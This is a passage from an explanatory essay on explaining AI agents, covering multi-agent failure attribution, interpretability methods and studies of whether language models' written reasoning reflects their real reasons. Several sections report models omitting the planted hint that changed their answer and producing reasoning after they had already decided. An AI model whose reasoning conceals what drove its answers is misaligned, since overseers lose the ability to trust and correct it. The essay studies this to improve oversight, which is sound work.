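| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

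With no explanation, Claude 3.5 chose the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time. The explanations the language models wrote without a simulator were therefore little or no help in predicting the car's behaviour. AXIS improved correctness for all five models and goal prediction for four, but action prediction got worse for three.

These results probably overstate how well AXIS works. For each question, the researchers scored AXIS's best-rated draft from any round but gave the language models working alone only one attempt. Most of the individual differences are also small compared with their margins of error, and no people rated the explanations. Still, DeepSeek-V3 made the least use of the questions about removing a vehicle or changing its actions and got the lowest correctness score, which suggests that the simulations contributed something. The researchers don't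 know how well AXIS would work with many more agents, such as the robots in a large warehouse.

### Explaining a system of LLM agents

The same difficulties now arise in office software. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which several LLM agents with different roles share a memory while a coordinator divides up the work. A small error by one agent can spread to the tasks that depend on that agent's work. They argue that explaining each model separately is not enough, and that explanations should cover everything the system does, from forming goals to evaluating the outcome. They propose this as a direction for research and don't test a method.

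*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for new theories and methods to study how the models' social setting combines with what they learned in training. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) is more optimistic. It agrees that groups of language models show behaviour that single models don't, but points out that these groups communicate in ordinary language. Researchers can read the messages and ask the agents about them, which they can't do with most complex systems.

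A practical first step is to find out whether the problem comes from the agents or from how they interact. In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) suggest changing the agents' roles, goals and interaction rules one at a time. The behaviour probably comes from the underlying model if it persists, and from the setup if it changes. For example, if a delivery robot gets stuck only when it meets another of the same make, the setup is probably the cause. The framework is conceptual, but the test is simple enough to use.

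Other work tries to locate the step that made a group of agents fail. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step in a failed run τ as

t* = the earliest step t for which R(τ, t) succeeds

R(τ, t) is the run τ with the action at step t replaced by the ideal one and the later steps simulated again. The agent that acted at step t* is responsible for the failure.

The definition is clear but fits some failures badly. In the corridor, a different waiting time for either robot would have ended the standoff. If the system happens to process robot A before robot B, robot A is at fault under the definition, although the two are in exactly the same position. If a run contains two mistakes that would each have made it fail, no single correction leads to success and the definition gives no answer.

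*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) can divide responsibility between steps. It has the agent choose a step again, continues the run from there, and measures how the chance of each outcome changes. For steps that interact, it estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of changing a step over every possible order of changes. Suppose it let each robot choose again from four waiting times. Changing one robot's time would reduce the chance of a tie from 1 to 1/4, and then changing the other's would make no further difference. The robot whose time changes first gets credit for the whole reduction of 3/4 and the other gets none, so on average each gets 3/8.

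That is a fair division, but readers can't tell from two equal scores that the times were the same. The method also relies on agents that may choose differently in a replay. LLM agents often do, but a robot programmed to wait two seconds will wait just as long again, and the replay would reveal no cause.

### Whether a record of the interaction would be enough

Someone who prefers to explain agents from their own plans and beliefs can reply that this shows only that the explainer needs more data. Neither robot's log contains the cause of the standoff, but comparing the two logs shows that both robots waited equally long in every round. An explainer that also had both plans could work out that the robots would keep blocking each other forever. The explanation would still start from the parts, but it would include the parts of both robots and the record of their encounter.

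The Uber investigation supports this reply. The investigators combined the car's recorded data, its camera footage and the design of each component to explain what no single component could. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) applies a similar approach to groups of LLM agents. It turns the log of a failed run into a graph of which steps affected which, then has a language model check separately for local errors, bad data passed from one agent to another, and repetitive loops like the one in the corridor.

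A good enough record also deals with most of the five reasons. If there is no single decision to explain, the explainer can use the whole sequence, and long sequences needn't be a problem. When Vineis and colleagues compared their reports on one LLM agent with human annotations, the reports scored an average of 0.90 on five runs of up to ten steps and 0.94 on four runs of more than 30. The sample is very small, but there is no sign that accuracy falls with length. Records from every component can show how each contributed, as they did for the Uber car. The explainer can account for competing goals if the agent records its priorities, as a TriQPAN agent does with its ratings. An agent with no explicit priorities is difficult to explain whether or not it interacts with anyone.

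An interaction is still hard to explain when information about the other party is unavailable. Two robots from the same company can share their logs, and two AgentSpeak agents could ask each other for reasons. But another company may refuse to share its data, and people don't keep logs. The NTSB never established how the woman in Tempe had reached the middle of the road before she began to cross. Better records inside the car would not have shown this, or what she expected the car to do.

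The growing number of possible histories is the hardest of the five obstacles to overcome. A record contains only the history that took place. It shows that the robots waited equally long, but also that they had the same wheels and carried similar parcels. To identify the waiting times as the cause, an explainer has to know what would have happened if they had been different. It can work this out from two short plans by reading them, but nobody can reliably predict what the other agents in a group of LLM agents would have done, so someone has to run the alternative. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes this position in its title.

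Running the alternatives is possible in principle but can take a very large number of reruns. In a run of 50 steps, changing each step once takes 50 reruns, changing every pair of steps takes 1,225, and trying every combination would take about 10¹⁵. Sampling reduces the number to a manageable level, as with CEMA's 100 simulations, but it can miss a rare combination that matters. Rerunning an LLM agent also means paying for its model calls again and requires a copy of the environment, so that the agent can send an email or cancel a booking without affecting the real world.

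## Whether an explanation gives the agent's real reasons

Replaying an agent's run with something changed can show what caused the outcome. It also helps with an older dispute about whether an outside explainer can give the agent's real reasons or only plausible ones.

### Two robots with different reasons

Suppose the delivery robot, Robot A, works in a school that buys a second robot, Robot B, from another company. Robot A drives through the yard when it believes the corridor is blocked. Robot B values quiet during lessons, so it uses the yard whenever a class is in session. On Tuesday at ten, a barrier blocks the corridor during lessons, and both robots take the same action of driving through the yard.

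Someone who watches them on Tuesday can't tell which robot has which reason, and a hundred more mornings like it wouldn't help. The difference appears only when the two conditions come apart:

| Corridor | Lessons | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Yes | Yard | Yard |
| Free | Yes | Corridor | Yard |
| Blocked | No | Yard | Corridor, as far as the barrier |
| Free | No | Corridor | Corridor |

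Instead of waiting for such a morning, the observer can clear the corridor during a lesson and send both robots out again. Robot A now takes the corridor, while robot B still takes the yard.

This suggests a general test of whether an explanation is faithful. Let f(c) be what the agent does in circumstances c, and let c′ be the same circumstances with one factor changed. The factor made a difference if

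f(c′) ≠ f(c)

An explanation that cites a factor as the reason for an action implies that changing the factor would have changed the action. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies this idea to language models that write an intermediate step, such as a checklist, before they decide. The tester keeps the input fixed, edits the checklist so that a different decision becomes correct, and checks whether the model's decision changes to match.

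Robot A acts on its belief about the corridor, so if its camera has mistaken a shadow for a barrier, the tester has to remove the shadow or delete the belief. A robot with both rules is harder to test. On Tuesday it would stay in the yard because of the lessons if someone cleared the corridor, and because of the barrier if someone cancelled the lessons. Changing one factor at a time, as Debrief does, would therefore suggest that neither was a reason. If an agent's choices are partly random, the tester also has to repeat each version of the test and compare how often the action occurs.

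The two robots also show that a policy graph can match an agent's performance without capturing its reasons. Gimenez-Abalos warns that a clear explanation may be "confabulation" by the explanation method. He argues that if a copy acting on the graph's frequencies performs as well as the original agent, the explanations must capture the same processes. But on mornings like Tuesday, a graph that mentions only the barrier would produce a perfect copy of robot B, which ignores barriers. Equal performance is still useful, because it shows that the graph reproduces the behaviour in the recorded situations.

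### Right actions for the wrong reasons

A user study of VISTA, the toolkit that explains a simulated fighter pilot from outside, ran into the same difficulty. Taylor and colleagues asked six software testers and six knowledge engineers, who program such agents, to check whether the pilot was behaving correctly. The participants read a description of how to intercept an enemy aircraft, then watched recordings of three missions. In one, the pilot did everything correctly. In another it selected the wrong missile, and in the third it began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed.

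Three testers and three engineers, chosen at random, used a display with VISTA's explanations. The other six used a reduced display with roughly the information the simulator normally shows, such as the aircraft's speed, heading and weapons. The explanation display added the pilot's goals, summaries of the situation, mission milestones, and the enemy's range and bearing.

Most participants in both groups spotted errors that were obvious from the aircraft's movements. But when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons, its errors were much harder to see from outside, and sometimes impossible. Most people with the explanations found errors more consistently. As a group, they were also better at describing the pilot's decisions and giving exact times and distances.

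With six people per display, the study is very weak evidence of how much the explanations helped. Taylor and colleagues report no scores or statistical tests. Even if all six people with explanations had caught an error and only three of the other six had, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time. No air combat experts were available to take part, and the task was simple. The advantage with distances may also have come from the extra range and bearing data rather than the explanations.

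The study also did not test whether the explanations were faithful. VISTA takes some of its reasons from a hand-written description of the agent's design, which may be out of date. The observation about hidden errors is more secure, since one example is enough to show that an agent can act correctly for the wrong reason.

### When a belief is one in name only

Someone who prefers to explain agents from their own data could say that the school needs no experiment, because an explainer can read the condition about the corridor in robot A's program and the one about lessons in robot B's. This assumes that the names in a program are accurate.

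In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a blog post about McDermott's paper, Ireson-Paine describes these as names for what programmers want a program to do, rather than what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's remedy, which is to rename the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding.

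Suppose robot B's program has an entry called `values_quiet`, which is true from nine to twelve on weekdays and false otherwise. An explainer that reads this entry will report that the robot took the yard because it values quiet, even in the school holidays, when the classrooms it drives around are empty. Quiet was the programmer's reason for writing the rule, but the robot responds only to the time. This would be easier to see if the entry were named G0034. The intervention test also exposes the problem. If the school cancels lessons one morning and the robot still uses the yard, the lessons weren't the reason.

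Beliefs can be misnamed in the same way. An explainer might also cite a belief that no plan uses, such as `blocked(corridor)` left in the database after a programmer rewrote the plans. Most of the BDI explainers described earlier would avoid this second mistake, because they cite beliefs that a plan's condition checks, but they still depend on the programmer's names to describe those beliefs.

A belief that guides an agent's choice may still come from software that nobody can read. Mitchell observes that most symbolic AI research dealt with reasoning about input that a system had already perceived. Explanations of BDI agents start at much the same point, so they can be faithful about the choice of the yard without explaining the camera's mistake about a shadow. A technician could light up the shadow and check whether the belief disappears. If it did, the test would show that the shadow caused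 the belief, but not how the network produced the belief from the shadow.

So testing is still necessary after reading an agent's internal data, but it is easier because the tester knows which entry to change.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

The problem of wishful names is more serious for LLM agents. Many language models write a long passage, usually called reasoning or a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to these names. They point out that training typically rewards a model for a correct final answer but does not guarantee that the text before it is correct. The text improves performance, but in their view it may do so without describing how the model reached its answer.

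Several experiments have tested this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced a model if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged whether the written reasoning in these cases acknowledged relying on the hint.

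It did so in 69.7% of these cases, which means that about three in ten passages left out the thing that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with model size. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
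| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to compare.

These rates depend on the method, so no single percentage describes how faithful written reasoning is. Young's second method, which searched for keywords and then had a panel of three language models judge the remaining cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because it counted any phrase like "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis but 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the study on which Young based the experiment.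 Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An explainer with access only to the answers would miss most of the influences that the model had written down in its reasoning.

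Models trained to reason at length seem to be better than ordinary ones at giving their real reasons. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), seven ordinary models rarely mentioned the cue that had influenced them. Reasoning models from Qwen, Google and DeepSeek did so more often, though the rates varied widely between cues.

### Causes that nobody planted

A planted hint is a convenient test because the researchers know what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour whose cause is not known in advance. Its system looks for unexpected responses in ordinary conversations, then has an investigating agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each one. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.

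In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program and said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only one of 30. The code did exactly the same thing in both versions, so the names had misled the model. (McDermott would presumably have enjoyed this example.)

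A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, so this kind of test is affordable for a single puzzling action. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning. In some cases, the reasoning was unfaithful even though no one had planted a hint.

Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that a model has special access to its own reasons. They trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. They ran this comparison on only two small models, so larger ones may differ. Still, someone who asks an LLM agent why it did something shouldn't assume that its answer is more accurate than an informed observer's.

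### Whether the action depends on the reasoning

Reasoning can leave out a cause and still be one itself. To find out, researchers change the text and see whether the action changes.

An agent's explanation sometimes doesn't give its real reasons. In one case, *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to begin from a premise denying that humans cause climate change. The agent's final answer was almost identical to its original one, with a similarity score of 0.97. The agent already had an answer to this well-known question and apparently didn't need the reasoning.

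The result is different when a model has to work something out. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which an agent reads a log of files, and one file is locked or unlocked partway through, before the agent has to act. Without written reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 pairs of logs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked, as if the change had never happened. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 pairs when it was locked and in 37 when it was unlocked. Its actions also depended strongly on whatever reasoning the researchers supplied.

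In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They took the prompt from one decision and added reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The agent then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the added reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move.

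They also added one sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct. This changed the agent's choice every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

The reasoning clearly influenced the agent's moves, but it was a poor guide to when the agent had decided. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the agent choose immediately. The move it chose typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the agent stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had already settled, usually hundreds of words earlier. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites similar work, in which models settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for show.

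In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the LLM agent moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. In the delivery robot's Jason program, by contrast, the belief "corridor blocked" automatically rules out the corridor plan. An explainer that attributes the same belief to an LLM agent can't assume that the belief affects the agent's choice.

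The gap may lie within the reasoning rather than between the reasoning and the action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had LLM agents play poker in a simulator that provides a reference action for every decision. When the agents stated a decision in a clearly marked place, they almost always carried it out; Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. More often, the stated decision didn't follow from the reasoning before it, for example because the agent had misapplied its own rule.

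### What this means for explainers that quote the reasoning

The experiments measure different properties, and a passage can have one without the others. *RFEval* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if it is consistent with the answer and changing it affects the answer. A passage could pass both tests and still omit the professor's opinion that led the model to write it. Young's test would detect the omission, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the passage affected the answer.

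Other measures alter the model instead of the text, by making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that faithfulness measured this way is related, but asymmetrically, to faithfulness measured by changing the context. It also warns that training a model to do well on one measure may not improve it on another. Most of these studies used small or outdated models, so their exact rates may not apply to newer agents.

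Tool calls and their results are the safest parts of an LLM agent's trace for an explainer to use. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt them from their objection because they have a meaning outside the model. If the agent searched the delivery log and the log showed 10:05, an explainer can report both as facts about the run. Vineis and colleagues' framework keeps such external evidence separate from the agent's own notes and requires each claim to point to an entry in the trace.

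A pointer to the agent's notes supports a weaker claim. Suppose an LLM controls a third robot at the school, and its reasoning includes the sentence "the corridor is blocked, so I'll use the yard". An explainer can quote this accurately even if the robot would have used the yard anyway, perhaps because a teacher had earlier told it to keep away from the classrooms. To find out whether the blocked corridor affected the choice, someone has to remove the barrier from the robot's input and rerun its reasoning enough times to see whether the choice changes. Deleting the sentence alone would test only whether the sentence mattered, and the robot might still make the same choice through different reasoning.

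The reasoning is still worth reading. In Young's study it acknowledged the hint more than half the time, and it can suggest which factor to test first. But a factor's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that it played no part, especially if the factor is an earlier answer or someone's opinion.

### What each route can support

Explanations can make three kinds of claim about an agent. For robot A, they might be that it drove through the yard at 10:00:03, that its program recorded a blocked corridor when it rejected the other plan, and that it would have taken the corridor if it hadn't believed this. The evidence for one doesn't automatically support the next:

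| Explainer | What happened | What the agent recorded as a reason | What caused the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a BDI agent's beliefs and plans | Yes, from the log | Yes | Usually, for the choice of a plan; not for how a neural network produced a belief |
| Adds a separate description of the agent's design | Yes, from the trace | Only if the trace includes it; the description gives the designers' reasons | Only if the description still matches the program |
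| Uses behaviour alone | Yes, as far as someone observed it | No | Only if the possible causes varied separately, or someone varied them |
| Quotes an LLM agent's reasoning | Yes, for tool calls and their results | Yes, as text the agent wrote | Only after a test that changes the supposed cause |

BDI explainers have an advantage in giving an agent's real reasons because they read the same conditions the program uses to select a plan. Anyone with the plans and the beliefs can therefore work out what the program would have done with a different belief. This holds only if the log is accurate and the explainer has the version of the program that was running.

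An outside explainer can reach equally strong conclusions about causes if it can rerun the agent. Often it can't, for example because nobody saved the agent's state or because the action was an accident that no one wants to repeat. It should then claim only what its evidence supports. For the LLM robot, it can report that the robot's notes describe the corridor as blocked, but it needs a test before claiming that the robot went through the yard because the corridor was blocked.

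## The same choice in explaining neural networks

Lighting up a shadow can show that the shadow made the delivery robot believe the corridor was blocked, but not how the camera software got from the shadow to that belief. If that software is a neural network, the answer is somewhere in a very large set of unlabeled numbers.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. The network's weights, which are set during training, determine how much each earlier activation counts. A Jason programmer writes `blocked(corridor)` and decides which plans will check it. Nobody does this for a network, so an explainer has to find out which parts matter and what to call them.

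Bottom-up work starts from neurons, features and circuits and builds up to behaviour. A feature is something about the input that the network represents, in one neuron or in a pattern across many. A circuit is a group of connected neurons or features that perform a task together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Top-down work starts from a behaviour or a concept, such as "blocked", and looks for where the network represents it. Both need access to the network's internals, so neither can be applied to as many agents as a policy graph, which needs only observations.

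### Tracing a circuit by changing its parts

To trace the robot's mistake from the bottom up, a technician could proceed as follows:

1. Show the network the shadowed corridor, which it classifies as blocked, and the same corridor with the lights on, which it classifies as free. Record all the activations both times.
2. Show it the shadowed corridor again, but overwrite one neuron's activation with the value from the lit corridor. Researchers call this activation patching. A cruder version, ablation, switches the neuron off.
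3. Measure how much the network's score for "blocked" changes:

   effect of neuron n = score(shadow) − score(shadow, with n patched)

4. Repeat this for other neurons and keep those with large effects. Find out in the same way which earlier neurons drive them and which later ones use their output.
5. Work out what each of these neurons does, and test this account on new pictures. Perhaps one neuron responds to long horizontal edges, and another treats such an edge at knee height as a barrier.

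Debrief tested a simulated pilot's reasons in much the same way, by deleting facts. Those facts already had names, such as "hostile", whereas circuit tracing produces results like "neuron 2,760 in layer 28".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" in two unrelated cases: when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. How one labels a neuron therefore depends on whether one looks at what activates it or at what it contributes.

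Patching one neuron at a time can also miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the output. Deleting one belief at a time would fail in the same way if a robot had two reasons for using the yard, because it would still use the yard for the other reason. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Finding a concept from contrasting prompts

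Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a well-known top-down method, representation engineering, in 2023. Suppose a language model controls a robot, and a technician wants to know whether the model represents the corridor as blocked:

1. Write many pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "there is a barrier in the corridor" and "there is no barrier in the corridor".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations at one layer. This gives a long list of numbers for each prompt, h⁺ with the barrier and h⁻ without it.
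3. Find the direction in which the two kinds of list differ. The simplest way is to average the differences:

   v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

4. To look for the concept in a new situation, record the activations h and compute h · v. A high value suggests that the model represents the corridor as blocked.
5. To test whether the model uses the direction, change h to h + αv or h − αv, where α sets the strength, and see whether the robot changes its route.

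The last step matters because a language model can represent something without acting on it, as when the agent moved into a wall even though it could say the way was blocked.

The technician never has to learn what any single neuron does, but does have to trust that the prompts isolate the right concept. A barrier is also bad news for a robot with a parcel, so the direction might represent bad news in general. Step 5 might not reveal this, since weakening a general representation of bad news could also send the robot back into the corridor. A better check would be to try prompts with bad news and no barrier.

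### Neither direction is free of assumptions

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that brain researchers have argued about bottom-up and top-down methods since their field began. Top-down studies can mislead when nobody tests their assumptions, because different mechanisms may produce the same observations. The possible confusion between "blocked" and "bad news" is an example.

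Supporters of the bottom-up approach hoped to avoid the problem by studying networks "without a priori theories". Vilas and colleagues reply that these researchers still choose which components to examine, at what level of detail, under which conditions, and which behaviours to count as a response. A person then has to interpret the results. Automated tools build in similar choices. Bottom-up studies also tend to begin with small problems in small networks, and their methods may not work on the large models people care about.

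Neuroscience is a cautionary example. Some researchers expected a complete wiring map of the brain to lead to explanations of how people think, but according to one critic the effort "overpromised and underdelivered". Brain circuits rarely match mental functions one to one, and there are too many possibilities to search without some idea of what to look for. For example, scientists had long known which circuits help process speech, but they understood those circuits better only after proposing steps that the processing might involve.

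Vilas and colleagues therefore want researchers to work in both directions and use each to constrain the other. They propose four levels of explanation, which for a model that answers "The capital of France is" with "Paris" would be roughly:

| Level | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Computational problem | Given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), return the missing attribute |
| Algorithm | Boost attributes linked to France and attributes linked to "capital", combine them, and pick the highest |
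| Primitive operations | Look up stored pairs, in which a pattern in the input retrieves associated information |
| Implementation | Particular layers of the network carry out the lookup |

They complain that many existing studies find a component that affects the answer and stop there. Knowing where a model carries a fact doesn't explain how the model retrieves it, and editing that place may not change the answer as expected.

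The table also shows why bottom-up explanation is much easier for a BDI agent. The delivery robot's programmer has already written the algorithm in terms of goals, conditions and plans, and an explainer that reads them relies on the programmer's assumptions about what to call things. A researcher explaining a network has to supply such assumptions and test them. Vilas and colleagues suggest asking how likely any given method would be to reveal that the supposed mechanism is absent.

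This part of their argument is convincing. Whether combining the two approaches works better in AI is less certain, because they propose a framework but don't compare it with the alternatives.

### The case against working from the bottom up

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and recommend spending much less on the bottom-up approach. They compare AI models to the weather, in which many small interactions produce patterns that no single part shows. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce an advanced model's terabytes of weights to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

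They also think the results have been poor. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components involved in one task. The components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences responded to quite different patterns in another. Sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Google DeepMind gave these autoencoders lower priority in March 2025.

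Hendrycks and Hiscott also count saliency maps among the failures, because one type hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. That result is little evidence about circuits, since saliency maps score parts of the input and don't break the network into components. The other examples are fair evidence that bottom-up work had been slow and its findings fragile.

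They recommend representation engineering instead, and report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. They also note that removing whole layers often changes a model's behaviour little, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation.

The argument from size applies to explaining a whole model at once and is weaker for single decisions. Someone who asks why the robot took the yard on Tuesday wants only the reasons for that choice. Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent can give its reasons in six factors, and this number need not grow with every plan the programmer adds. A network's decision may have far more causes than a BDI agent's, but researchers can measure whether it does. Top-down methods also simplify, and a single direction for "blocked" may miss unusual obstacles just as easily as a short description of a circuit might.

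Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that nobody has shown that AI reasoning consists of processes people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Philosophy alone won't settle the disagreement, and the more direct challenge to Hendrycks and Hiscott came from new evidence about neurons.

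### Neurons are more readable than researchers thought

For years, most researchers believed that single neurons were a poor place to start because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts into features, and studied the features instead of the neurons.

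In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the early examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as a single job. Even so, they differ sharply from the 2023 result of a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

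In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, were accurate. AI agents wrote the descriptions. Using them, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a given passage or in random text. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Descriptions tested this way are much better protected against wishful naming than a name a programmer chooses, such as `values_quiet`, because a wrong description should lead to wrong predictions.

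Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The John neuron contributes to two unrelated facts, but it adds the same name each time. Facts involved many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts, so the facts were still readable.

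These findings support the bottom-up approach. They also let its defenders reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott that some of the earlier failures may have come from weak tools and a mistaken belief that neurons were unreadable. That belief is a good example of what Vilas and colleagues warned about. According to Cammarata, the only published circuit that seemed to show an image model spreading a concept across unrelated neurons had been misread.

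*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because knowing what most neurons stand for is like having a list of a robot's beliefs without its plans.

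The connections between neurons are harder to interpret than the conditions in a plan. In Jason, if a plan has the condition that the corridor is free, the robot checks that the corridor is free before choosing the plan. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes strong connections between parts of a network that are useless or even harmful to the model. Some link parts that are never active together, so an explainer that took every strong connection equally seriously would report influences that never occur.

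Readable neurons also need to be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Hendrycks and Hiscott said something similar about sparse autoencoders. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons worked about as well as methods that require training.

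### Translating activity into text

Ten days after Shone and Dunlap published, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its main aim, which had been to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into parts. The team now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete account has proven difficult while translating a model's internal activity into text is going well. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

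This is urgent partly because an LLM agent's written reasoning, already an unreliable guide to its reasons, may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how such a translation can work. It uses two modified copies of the model:

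1. The first copy receives the activations h from one layer and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations, producing ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

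An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English question in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify causes. When the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

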